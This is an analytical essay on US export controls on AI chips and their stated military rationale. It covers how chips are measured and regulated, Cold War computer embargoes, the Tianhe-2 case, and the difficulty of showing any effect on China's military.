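# Restricting AI chips on national-security grounds: the stated reasons and the evidence of their effect on military AI

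## What is restricted, and what would count as an effect

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 are the best-known examples. Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell the most powerful ones to China, and in 2023 it extended the requirement to a longer list of countries that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. Some allies have introduced their own controls, mostly on the machines that make chips.

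The stated reason is largely military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, announced the first of these rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS said China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to improve the speed and accuracy of its military planning, logistics and autonomous systems. It also cited human rights abuses. BIS did not estimate how much a chip shortage would hinder any of this.

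### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To run the model, a computer multiplies the parameters by numbers that encode the input and adds up the results. Each basic step, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Any processor can do this, but an AI chip does many thousands of these steps at once. It also has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the processor so that the parameters arrive fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

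Training is the process of making a model from data. The model's parameters are first set at random. The computer then feeds the model a batch of data, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps until it has gone through all the data, which for the largest language models is trillions of words. Inference is running the finished model.

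Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this threshold as already dated, since the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months. An A100 performs at most about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so one chip would need a little over a thousand years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand A100s would need 37 days at their theoretical peak, but two to four months is more realistic because chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Large models also need many chips for their memory. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each occupy two terabytes, and the larger version of the A100 holds 80 gigabytes, so just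 storing such a model takes 25 chips.

A finished model needs only a tiny fraction of the computing used in training to produce a single answer, and one server can often do it. Inference requires many chips when millions of people use a model or when many copies of it work on long tasks. A country short of chips might therefore train its models late, or train them on time and be unable to run enough copies. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy to a handful of chips far from the cluster that trained it, and a small enough model can run inside a vehicle or a drone. Armies mostly need inference in the field, which takes far less hardware than training.

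Governments that want to slow a rival's AI have settled on restricting compute (the computing power available for training or running AI), though they could in principle restrict data, algorithms or finished models. Ansari, summarising earlier work, gives three reasons for this choice. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, while an algorithm can't be withdrawn once it is published. Operations can be counted, and the count is a rough proxy for what a model can do.

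### Item, destination, user, use

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on four things, one of which is the item. The Commerce Control List assigns controlled goods a code. AI chips above a set performance fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

The restrictions also depend on a chip's destination. US rules sort countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The list for AI chips is longer than D:5 because chips sent to a neutral country can be shipped on to an embargoed one. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the list had about 40 countries before BIS added five more in November 2026.

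The licence requirement applies anywhere in the world to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by taking delivery in Frankfurt. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence. Under a policy BIS adopted in 2022, if a foreign government spends 60 days blocking a check on how a buyer is using US goods, BIS puts the buyer on a list of unverified parties. After another 60 days of obstruction, it begins to move the buyer to the Entity List.

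End use is the last of the four. A chip that needs no licence for one customer may need one if the seller knows it will be used in a Chinese supercomputer or by a military. For a long time this left rented computing power largely outside the controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a firm selling computing time ships nothing to its customer and so exports nothing. A rule of November 2026 now restricts the largest such arrangements.

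When a chip needs an export licence, whether it can be shipped depends on the policy officials use to review applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for applications to send AI chips to D:5 countries or Macau. It set a presumption of approval for other listed countries, unless the buyer's parent company was based in a D:5 country. Officials reviewed applications for some multinationals' chip factories in China case by case. For certain less powerful chips, the rule waived the licence and required only advance notice, which officials had 25 days to examine, but the waiver excluded military users and military uses. A government can therefore allow many chip exports or almost none without changing the list of controlled items.

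### Chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a chip can go from Taiwan to Shanghai without entering the United States. US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out the principle that a foreign-made item comes under US export regulations if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product.

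An AI chip meets the test if it satisfies two conditions. It must be on the control list, which in practice means that it is powerful enough for 3A090. It must also depend on listed US technology, either through the software or know-how that went into it or through the factory that made it. The factory route is very broad, because a single "major component" of the plant is enough, and that term covers any equipment essential to production, including testing machines. Advanced chip factories all contain American tools, so it is hard to see how a leading-edge chip could fail to meet this second condition.

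Under the November 2024 text, the rule applied only if the seller also knew that the chip was going to a listed country or to a company with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule now has worldwide scope, which BIS kept when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The chip is therefore subject to US rules wherever it goes, but not every sale needs a licence. The exporter must still check the item, destination, user and use to determine whether one is required.

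The direct product rule covers Chinese chip designs as well as American ones. The same restriction applies when a Chinese company wants TSMC to manufacture an AI chip it has designed, because TSMC's factory in Taiwan uses American machines. Chinese designers therefore depend on factories in China, which are subject to separate controls on chipmaking equipment.

### Measuring a chip

Regulators need a number to separate restricted chips from the rest. Since 2023 the main one has been total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

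TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulates the chip can theoretically perform in a second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers that it multiplies. The 2 is there because manufacturers' data sheets count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Anyone reading a data sheet can therefore leave out the 2 and multiply the advertised operations by the bit length.

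For the A100 the advertised figure is about 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits:

312 × 16 = 4,992

This puts it just above the line of 4,800 that BIS drew in 2023.

Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. A chip that manages 300 trillion operations at 16 bits can typically manage 600 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a score of 4,800. If the results differ, the highest counts. Manufacturers also often advertise a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the formula uses the ordinary, dense figure.

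TPP measures only a chip's peak rate of arithmetic. It leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, although both affect how well a cluster trains a large model, and memory often limits inference more than arithmetic does. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore perform quite differently. TPP is convenient because it can be added up across chips, as in the data-centre rule of November 2026, which applies above a total of 12 million TPP, or roughly 2,400 A100s.

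### From chips to soldiers

BIS's reasoning in 2023 was that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons, and that China seeks the chips for models that would help it surpass the United States militarily. Spelled out, this is a chain of four links:

1. Fewer AI chips reach the rival.
2. Its developers therefore have less compute.
3. Its AI is therefore weaker, later or scarcer.
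4. Its military is therefore less capable than it would have been.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Developers who lose access to Nvidia's chips may find compute elsewhere, such as from domestic manufacturers. If they do have less compute, they may still build comparable models by using it more efficiently. And a country's best models may be months behind without affecting its armed forces, if those forces use small models that are several years old anyway. So even a reliable count of missing chips can establish only the first step.

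The more direct route is for a military, or a laboratory or contractor working for it, to buy restricted chips for its own use. The national total matters much less here, because a weapons laboratory that wants to simulate an explosion or train a model to recognise ships may need only dozens or hundreds of chips, while a leading AI company needs tens of thousands. If controls halve a country's supply, its armed forces won't necessarily lose half of theirs, because the government can give them priority and leave civilian companies with the shortage. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which draws on civilian firms and universities for military modernisation, makes such priority plausible and also makes the two routes harder to tell apart.

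### What would count as evidence

The natural evidence for the first link is shipment data, such as customs records, company revenues, and licences granted and refused. Some of this evidence is not public. BIS explained in 2023 that a statute requires it to withhold certain licensing information unless release is in the national interest, with limited exceptions for congressional committees. Smugglers also deliberately leave few records. Ansari argues that the controls rely on an ability to check who is using a chip after the sale, to notice diversion through third countries, and to stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips, but provide none of these abilities.

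Evidence for the second link has to cover all the compute that developers can use, including domestic chips, older stock and capacity rented abroad. Chips in a warehouse, or in a cluster with poor software, add little usable compute. What the compute is used for also matters, because a country could have an enormous amount and use most of it for online shopping. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) for what earlier rules called AI, exempts systems that recommend products and videos on the ground that they pose less of a threat.

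The third link is easier to study than the others, because companies publish models and outsiders can test them. Researchers can compare test results and release dates, and look for signs of rationing, such as a developer being unable to offer a model to every customer who wants it. But it is hard to tell whether a shortage of chips made a model weaker. Worse data or fewer experienced engineers may be the cause, and a developer who blames the shortage has some interest in doing so.

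The fourth link requires much more evidence. Someone would have to show which AI systems a military uses, that those systems depend on compute the controls made scarce, and that the military performs worse as a result.

All four comparisons have to be with what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival had 100 units of compute in 2022 and has 300 in 2026. The controls halved its 2026 compute if it would otherwise have reached 600, but did nothing if it would have reached 300 anyway. Its compute tripled in either case, so that growth alone can't show whether the controls worked.

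The controls also change the behaviour being measured. Buyers who expect a restriction stock up beforehand, and the surge in purchases before the rule and the slump after it exaggerate the rule's effect. BIS gave stockpiling as a reason for acting quickly in 2022, since a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to do it. Over a longer period, substitution reduces the controls' effect. A member of Congress passed on to BIS a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American ones. Chips from a rival's own industry should be counted against the controls only if the controls caused the rival to build that industry, and it is often unclear whether they did.

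Researchers can still narrow the range by extending the sales trend from before the controls or by comparing Chinese companies with American ones that have similar ambitions. Abrupt policy changes probably help most, because a restriction that begins or ends on a known date leaves less room for other explanations. None of these methods works well for the fourth link, because armed forces do not publish test scores and have reasons both to hide and to exaggerate what they can do. The government imposing the controls may know more, but it keeps its intelligence classified and has a policy to defend. Procurement notices provide some public evidence, but a tender (a published request for bids) shows only that a buyer wanted something, not that it arrived. Military equipment also takes years to develop, so much of what an army fields in 2026 was decided on before the first chip rule, and even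 someone with full access might not be able to see a real effect yet.

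## Computers withheld from military rivals, 1949 to 2018

Governments kept fast computers from military rivals for decades before anyone used them to train large AI models. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, whose members agreed on lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries because the goods had military value. CoCom added computers to the lists in 1958 and lasted until 1994. No treaty bound the members, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the United States was the only one of the 17 members that also restricted re-exports (resale by the first foreign buyer).

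The case for including computers in export controls rested on a few military tasks that need a lot of arithmetic. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded by the US Commerce Department, identifies nuclear weapon design and code-breaking as the traditional ones. Weapon designers simulate an explosion by dividing the bomb into small cells and repeatedly calculating the pressure and temperature in each over tiny steps of time. Code-breakers test enormous numbers of possible keys. In 1991 the White House also named missiles. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that the controls mattered for strategic defence and for anti-submarine warfare, in which computers pick out the faint sound of a submarine from the noise of the sea.

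CoCom did not stop every sale. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how Washington kept Britain in the arrangement by letting it sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling the faster ones. In the mid-1970s the Ford administration let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell several large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, and it approved others for air traffic control and a truck plant. The Carter and Reagan administrations then cancelled several sales of powerful machines, partly in response to the invasion of Afghanistan. A foreign buyer of a supercomputer might have to accept safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance and software that recorded what the machine did.

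### Why Soviet computers lagged

From 1967, Soviet engineers worked on copying IBM's System/360, the leading family of mainframe computers. According to Wikipedia's *Soviet computing technology smuggling*, their first copy derived from a 360/40 smuggled in through Poland and their second from a 370/145, and much of the work took place before 1972. IBM had announced the 360 in 1964, so the first copies came about eight years behind the original. Some delay was unavoidable because engineers could not copy a machine before it was on sale. Copying also let Soviet users run the large stock of software already written for IBM computers.

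Supercomputers were harder to get. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which the Soviet Union or its allies secretly acquired and used one, and they call the embargo effective "beyond reasonable expectations". Soviet factories could not make single processors as fast as Western ones, so Soviet scientists built their own supercomputers by linking many modest processors. The most powerful model to enter series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, had a peak speed of 94 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part) a second. The American Cray-1 had reached 160 million in 1976. The Soviet Union was therefore about a decade behind in the machines it made in any quantity.

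Much of the evidence on the causes of the lag points to Soviet industry. Galeev and Sastry, drawing on Soviet archives, describe a truck plant, military factories, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines, and organisations bid against one another. The planned economy was bad at getting scarce computers to the people who could use them best, and presumably would have had the same trouble with computers it bought legally. Goodman and colleagues add that Soviet designers felt pressure to seem on par with the West, and that they tried many kinds of supercomputer without producing ones that met users' needs. The industry did not recover when restrictions loosened around 1990. Most projects ended or ran short of money, and Russian customers preferred imported workstations.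 But the whole economy was collapsing then, so this is a poor test of the embargo's effect.

The embargo also contributed to the weakness of Soviet industry, because CoCom restricted equipment for making chips as well as finished computers. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), a history thesis on the 1960s, argues that changes in Western controls produced corresponding changes in Soviet policy. The decision to copy IBM may have been one of those changes. None of these accounts estimates how much each cause contributed to the Soviet lag. The embargo probably kept out the fastest machines and made the rest expensive, and Soviet industry then got little out of the computers it had. Galeev and Sastry go further and conclude that CoCom worked, although most of what they report is evasion of the controls.

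It is harder still to show that the lag weakened the Soviet military. The most useful case is a failure of the embargo in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools under false descriptions. Galeev and Sastry credit the tools with making Soviet submarines quieter. If that is right, CoCom had until then been denying the Soviet navy something it needed. But these were tools for shaping propellers, not computers for scientific work. The navy also had another reason to make its submarines quieter, since the Walker spy ring had told it how well the Americans could hear them. The record on smuggled computers is less clear. Galeev and Sastry list the diversion of a VAX computer in 1983 among the cases that directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design, but Wikipedia describes the attempt to import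 a VAX-11/782 that year as a failure.

### A limit that kept moving

By the 1980s factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and no government could track them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. The strictest controls now applied to supercomputers, almost all of which came from the United States and Japan. The two governments had agreed in 1984 to control supercomputer exports jointly. At first they listed the ten or so fastest models, and in 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold.

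The limit was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP for AI chips, MTOPS adjusted a machine's peak speed for the length of the numbers it processed. In 1991 a computer counted as a supercomputer if it reached 195 MTOPS. Within two years, some office workstations were that fast. When Bill Clinton visited the manufacturer Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because her company's workstations had passed it.

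The US government raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. In October 1995 President Clinton announced separate limits of 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Several more increases followed, and in 2002 President George W. Bush set the limit at 190,000, almost a thousand times what it had been eleven years earlier. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for the US Congress, put most new desktop computers of 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary PC could by then exceed the civilian limit of 1995.

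Expandable computers added to the problem of rising chip speeds. Manufacturers had begun to sell machines with room for extra processors, so a buyer could order one below the limit and then insert boards that took it above. Dealers and resellers handled many of these sales, and often no single company knew where a machine had ended up. Buyers could also link cheap workstations into a cluster, and there was no agreed way to calculate a cluster's MTOPS. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already described fixed thresholds as obsolete and recommended indexing them.

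Some in Washington disputed that the limit had to rise. In 1997 Congress required licences, advance notice and checks after delivery for fast computers going to certain countries, and in 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that many members felt the executive branch had raised the threshold several times without clearly explaining the consequences for national security. Manufacturers replied that foreign competitors would make the sales instead.

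### The test proposed in 1995

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a method. They start from three premises. Some important military problems must be impossible to solve properly without a fast computer. A hostile country must have the scientific and military ability to use the results. And the computers must be controllable. If either of the first two premises is false, the control has no purpose, and if the third is false, it won't work.

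They then turn the first and third premises into numbers. Let U be the speed of the fastest computer whose sale nobody can effectively control, and R the speed of the fastest computer the rival already has from its own or other uncontrolled sources. The rival can have whichever is greater:

L = max(U, R)

Each military task has a minimum m, the speed of the slowest computer that can do it. Export controls can't prevent any task whose m is below L. If some important tasks have an m above L, the control threshold should lie between L and the lowest such m. If none do, the government has no reason to control computers.

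*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study of US export controls on high-performance computers, estimated that the lowest enforceable threshold in mid-1995 was 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Mass-produced Western machines, which were too widely available to control, set this minimum because they had overtaken anything that Russia, China or India could build. The next group of military tasks required at least about 7,000 MTOPS and another required about 10,000, so a threshold could still restrict access to the computers needed for them. But the study expected the minimum to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

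To find the minimums, they asked engineers to name the least powerful computer that could do their work. Lockheed had designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a computer rated at 189 MTOPS, and its specialists thought that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. A rival could have designed such an aircraft without a supercomputer, but it would also have needed advanced materials. The team that designed the later F-22 fighter used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, also well below L.

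The two traditional justifications, nuclear weapon design and code-breaking, did badly on this test. Goodman and colleagues argue that designing a nuclear weapon doesn't take enormous computing power, since American scientists designed the first ones with mechanical calculators. Designing more advanced weapons takes at least 1,500 MTOPS, but it also takes data from real explosions, and without that data no computer available in 1995 was likely to be enough. Code-breaking can be done on a cluster of ordinary workstations, because each processor can try a different batch of keys independently. Most of the tasks that remained above L were in military operations, such as processing radar images aboard an aircraft or signals from long lines of underwater microphones. These tasks needed computers that were both fast and small enough to carry, which ruled out clusters.

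*Building on the Basics* (1995) became much of the basis for Clinton's decision that October, according to the catalogue entry at Georgia Tech, where Goodman later taught. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge some of the method's limits. They had about three months, could conduct interviews about only a small fraction of the roughly 700 projects on their list, and left it largely to intelligence agencies to judge what rivals could do with the computers. The test also treats a military task as either possible or impossible, although a slower computer may still do the job but take much longer or cost more. An export control that causes a delay of some years may be worth having, and Goodman and colleagues say that the United States benefits when rivals obtain technology late and at greater expense.

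### The Tianhe-2 case

In the 1990s China was a minor producer of supercomputers. A military university in Changsha, now known in English as the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), had begun work on an equivalent of the Cray-1 in 1978. Its Galaxy-1 passed state tests in 1983, and the successor to Galaxy-1 did so in 1992. NUDT later built fast machines from American parts, including Tianhe-2, which contained 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators. In June 2013 Tianhe-2 reached the top of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. It ran the ranking's standard test at 33.9 petaflops, or 33,900 trillion floating-point operations a second.

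NUDT planned to install newer Intel accelerators in Tianhe-2 in 2015, raising its theoretical peak from 55 petaflops to about 100. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to ship the chips, and then refused Intel's application. The following February, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), which listed NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS justified the listing by saying that NUDT had used American components in Tianhe-2 and the earlier Tianhe-1A, and that the US government believed both machines were in use for "nuclear explosive activities". It published no evidence of such use. Suppliers would need a licence to send the four organisations anything subject to US export rules, but officials would review applications case by case. In the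 same notice BIS applied a stricter policy, a presumption of denial, to seven people and firms that it accused of supporting a terrorist network.

China met the first two premises of the 1995 test better than most countries. It had carried out 45 nuclear tests before stopping in 1996, which gave it the data a simulation needs. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that such a country can use fast computers to develop weapons with fewer tests or none, and to hide its progress. The sudden refusal came close to a natural experiment on the remaining question, whether Washington could still control the computers.

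In June 2016 the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi took first place in the TOP500 at 93 petaflops, and it stayed there until June 2018. All 40,960 of its processors were designed in China. NUDT rebuilt its computer as Tianhe-2A, replacing the Intel accelerators with its own Matrix-2000 chips but keeping Intel processors to run them. Tianhe-2A entered the June 2018 ranking at 61.4 petaflops, with a peak of just over 100.

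One reading is that the ban backfired by pushing China to make its own chips. NUDT had bought foreign accelerators for two successive machines, first from Nvidia and then from Intel, and switched to its own only after the United States cut off its supply. There is a precedent in India, which received an American Cray in 1986 under safeguards that kept Indian scientists away from the machine. Goodman and colleagues report that frustration with such conditions and with the price of foreign supercomputers led Indian institutes to build their own from processors that anyone could buy.

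The other reading is that China would have developed the chips anyway, which explains TaihuLight much better. Its processor belonged to the ShenWei family, which had already powered a supercomputer in Jinan in 2011. Designing a new processor and building a machine around it usually takes several years, but TaihuLight appeared 22 months after Intel learned that it needed a licence. The group that developed TaihuLight was separate from NUDT, and the Wuxi centre was not on the 2015 list.

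The ban probably affected Tianhe-2A. NUDT presented the Matrix-2000 at a conference in Frankfurt in July 2015, less than a year after the Commerce Department's letter to Intel, so work on the chip had almost certainly begun before the letter. But NUDT's published plan had been to use Intel's chips, and without the ban it might not have used its own in its main supercomputer. The ban most likely made a backup project necessary. Chinese planners had also lived with computer embargoes since the 1950s and had good reason to develop their own processors before the next one. If they did so because they expected a ban, then work that began before 2014 was also a response to export controls, though not to this one.

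NUDT lost two to three years, because the machine it had planned for 2015 was ready only in 2017 or 2018. The delay for China as a whole was shorter, at least by the TOP500 ranking, but that ranking uses a benchmark of dense calculations that suit almost any supercomputer. Many physical simulations spend more of their time fetching data from memory. On HPCG, a benchmark that reflects such workloads, TaihuLight reached 0.37 petaflops in 2016, while the original Tianhe-2 reached 0.58. Programmers also had to rewrite their software for TaihuLight's new processor. A scientist with a simulation to run in 2016 may therefore have been better off using the Intel-based Tianhe-2, which was still in service because the ban had stopped only its upgrade. If weapon designers were using Tianhe-2, they could continue to do so, and no public evidence shows whether the missing upgrade held them back.

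The United States later extended the restrictions to other Chinese supercomputer builders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) named NUDT, the manufacturer Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology as the leaders of China's work on next-generation supercomputers, and described the Wuxi institute as owned by a PLA research institute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added the Wuxi supercomputing centre, Sunway Microelectronics, Phytium and a Shanghai chip design centre to the list. Until the 2022 rule, which covered all of China, Chinese buyers not on the list could still order the fastest American chips for ordinary civilian use. NUDT continued to seek American chips even after that rule.

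## How AI chips became a military question, 2017 to 2024

Until 2022 the United States kept fast computers from particular Chinese institutions and let almost everyone else in China buy American chips. The case for broader restrictions drew heavily on public statements by China's leaders and military officers. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th congress that the PLA should speed up "intelligentization", the use of AI and related technologies in war. In Chinese doctrine, this follows mechanization and "informatization", the use of information technology for command, precision strikes and operations in space and cyberspace. China repeated the goal in a 2019 defence white paper and in the five-year plan that began in 2021.

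*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) cites Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, who called intelligentization a rare opportunity to overtake competitors "on the curve". On this view, a military that trails in conventional weapons might catch up when the technology of war changes. The PLA has never published an official account of how it would fight an intelligentized war, so outsiders rely on its journals. Bresnick, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, read 130 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022, written mainly by officers, defence engineers and academics. Most of these writers expected AI to merge data from many sensors, speed up decisions, coordinate drones and make strikes more accurate.

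In 59 of the articles, the writers also discussed obstacles. Many thought China was behind the United States. They complained most about data, sensors, communications and the unreliability of AI. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data to train on, and exercises are a poor substitute. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others doubted that military networks could carry enough video from drones, or that anyone could trust a system that cannot explain its recommendations.

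Only a few authors mentioned a shortage of computing power or the need for Chinese-made chips. This could mean that chips were never the main constraint on the PLA's use of AI. But nearly all the articles appeared before October 2022, while Chinese laboratories could still buy the chips they wanted, so the authors had less reason to list chips as an obstacle. Bresnick also warns that the authors may not have known about the most advanced military projects, or may not have been free to describe them.

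### Civilian firms and a missile laboratory

Military-civil fusion was the other Chinese policy that worried Washington. In January 2017 the party set up a commission under Xi to direct it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), state media called chips the "main battlefield" of the strategy.

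Phytium, a chip designer in Tianjin, became the best-known example. Its processors grew out of work at NUDT, the military university that had built Tianhe-2. In April 2021 the Washington Post reported that a supercomputer with Phytium chips was simulating hypersonic missiles at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which has close ties to the PLA. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. Engineers simulate the airflow around them and the heat on their surfaces because testing every design in a wind tunnel or in flight is slow and expensive. Phytium had designed its chips with American software, and TSMC had made them in Taiwan.

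The same week, BIS put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that supercomputing was vital to developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS gave the same general reason for listing all seven, which was that they supported China's military actors, its military modernisation or its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It did not publish evidence about a particular missile.

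The Phytium case showed that a nominally commercial company could sell processors made with Western tools to a weapons laboratory. It had little to do with AI, because Phytium makes general-purpose processors and the laboratory was solving physics equations. In its later AI rules, BIS repeated the concern from these supercomputer cases and reused some of the evidence. To support its concerns in the October 2022 rule, it cited 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including four listed in 2015 over nuclear weapons work, five listed in 2019 and the seven listed in 2021.

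### What the PLA was buying

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to study AI and defence, delivered its final report. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Its export-control proposals centred on the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would jointly refuse to sell to China.

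CSET researchers Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu identified 97 AI chips of American design in thousands of Chinese purchase records (CSET, 2022). The records were public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020, according to eeNews Europe's *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China, says report*. Nearly all the AI chips in them were designed by Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi and made in Taiwan or South Korea. The researchers found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers, although classified purchases might look different.

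The PLA often bought finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies, rather than ordering chips from an American firm or its distributor. These suppliers had bought the chips for many other purposes as well. CSET's study, *Silicon Twist*, concluded that controls aimed at particular users were probably not enough to keep AI chips from the Chinese military, since regulators would struggle to track the chips or the many intermediaries. In its summary of the study, CSET recommended new controls together with allies, particularly Taiwan and South Korea, and acknowledged that the study gave only a limited view of what the military could get.

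The study is good evidence that the PLA preferred American designs and that a blacklist would leak. It is much weaker evidence about the most powerful chips, because Nvidia launched the A100 only in May 2020. The data-centre chip before it, the V100, performs 125 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000. The limit that BIS set in 2022 was 4,800, and the V100 would not have been covered by the stricter limits of 2023 either. China could therefore probably have kept buying most of the chips in these records under the later rules. The records also involve very few chips, and a restriction meant to keep a few hundred chips from an army has to be almost perfect in a country that imports hundreds of thousands.

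### As large a lead as possible

The US government began with letters to individual companies. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that sales of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia now required a licence. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of military use or diversion to a military user. AMD received a similar letter about its fastest AI chip.

Three weeks later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a more ambitious policy in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. The United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that this no longer suited the strategic environment, and that the United States now had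 to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

Under a sliding scale, officials raise the limit every few years, as they did for computers in the 1990s, so a rival can always buy machines a fixed distance behind the best. If the limit stays fixed, that gap grows as chips improve. At the 4,800 limit, the best unrestricted chip in 2022 was almost as powerful as an A100, which scores 4,992. The H100, which entered production that year, scores about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, the leading chip when it was announced in March 2024, scores about 36,000, or about 7.5 times the unchanged limit.

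Sullivan cited the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could do more than prevent sales. He said that the sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and that export controls could over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities". He gave no comparable evidence for China, and argued instead that advances in computing were driving military modernisation along with nearly every field of science.

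A commenter later complained to BIS that Sullivan's speech marked a major shift in policy and that the United States would struggle to keep such a lead if it alienated its allies. BIS replied that its October 2022 controls were "consistent with" the policy he had described and that rapid technological change had made them necessary.

### The reasons in the October 2022 rule

BIS issued the rule on 7 October 2022. In its introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave these reasons for restricting chips and supercomputers:

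- China was using them to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate.
- It was using them to improve autonomous military systems, including radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which equipment learns to recognise and counter unfamiliar signals.
- It was using them for calculations in designing and testing weapons, among them nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced missiles, and for analysing their effects on a battlefield.
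- They could help China collect and analyse intelligence.
- China was using AI surveillance tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for their basic rights.

BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment, because a country that could make its own advanced chips would no longer need to import them. BIS said China was already producing advanced chips for weapons and could use the same equipment to make more. It quoted an intelligence assessment that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The assessment gave reason for concern about China's arsenal, but BIS published no evidence of how much the expansion depended on imported chips.

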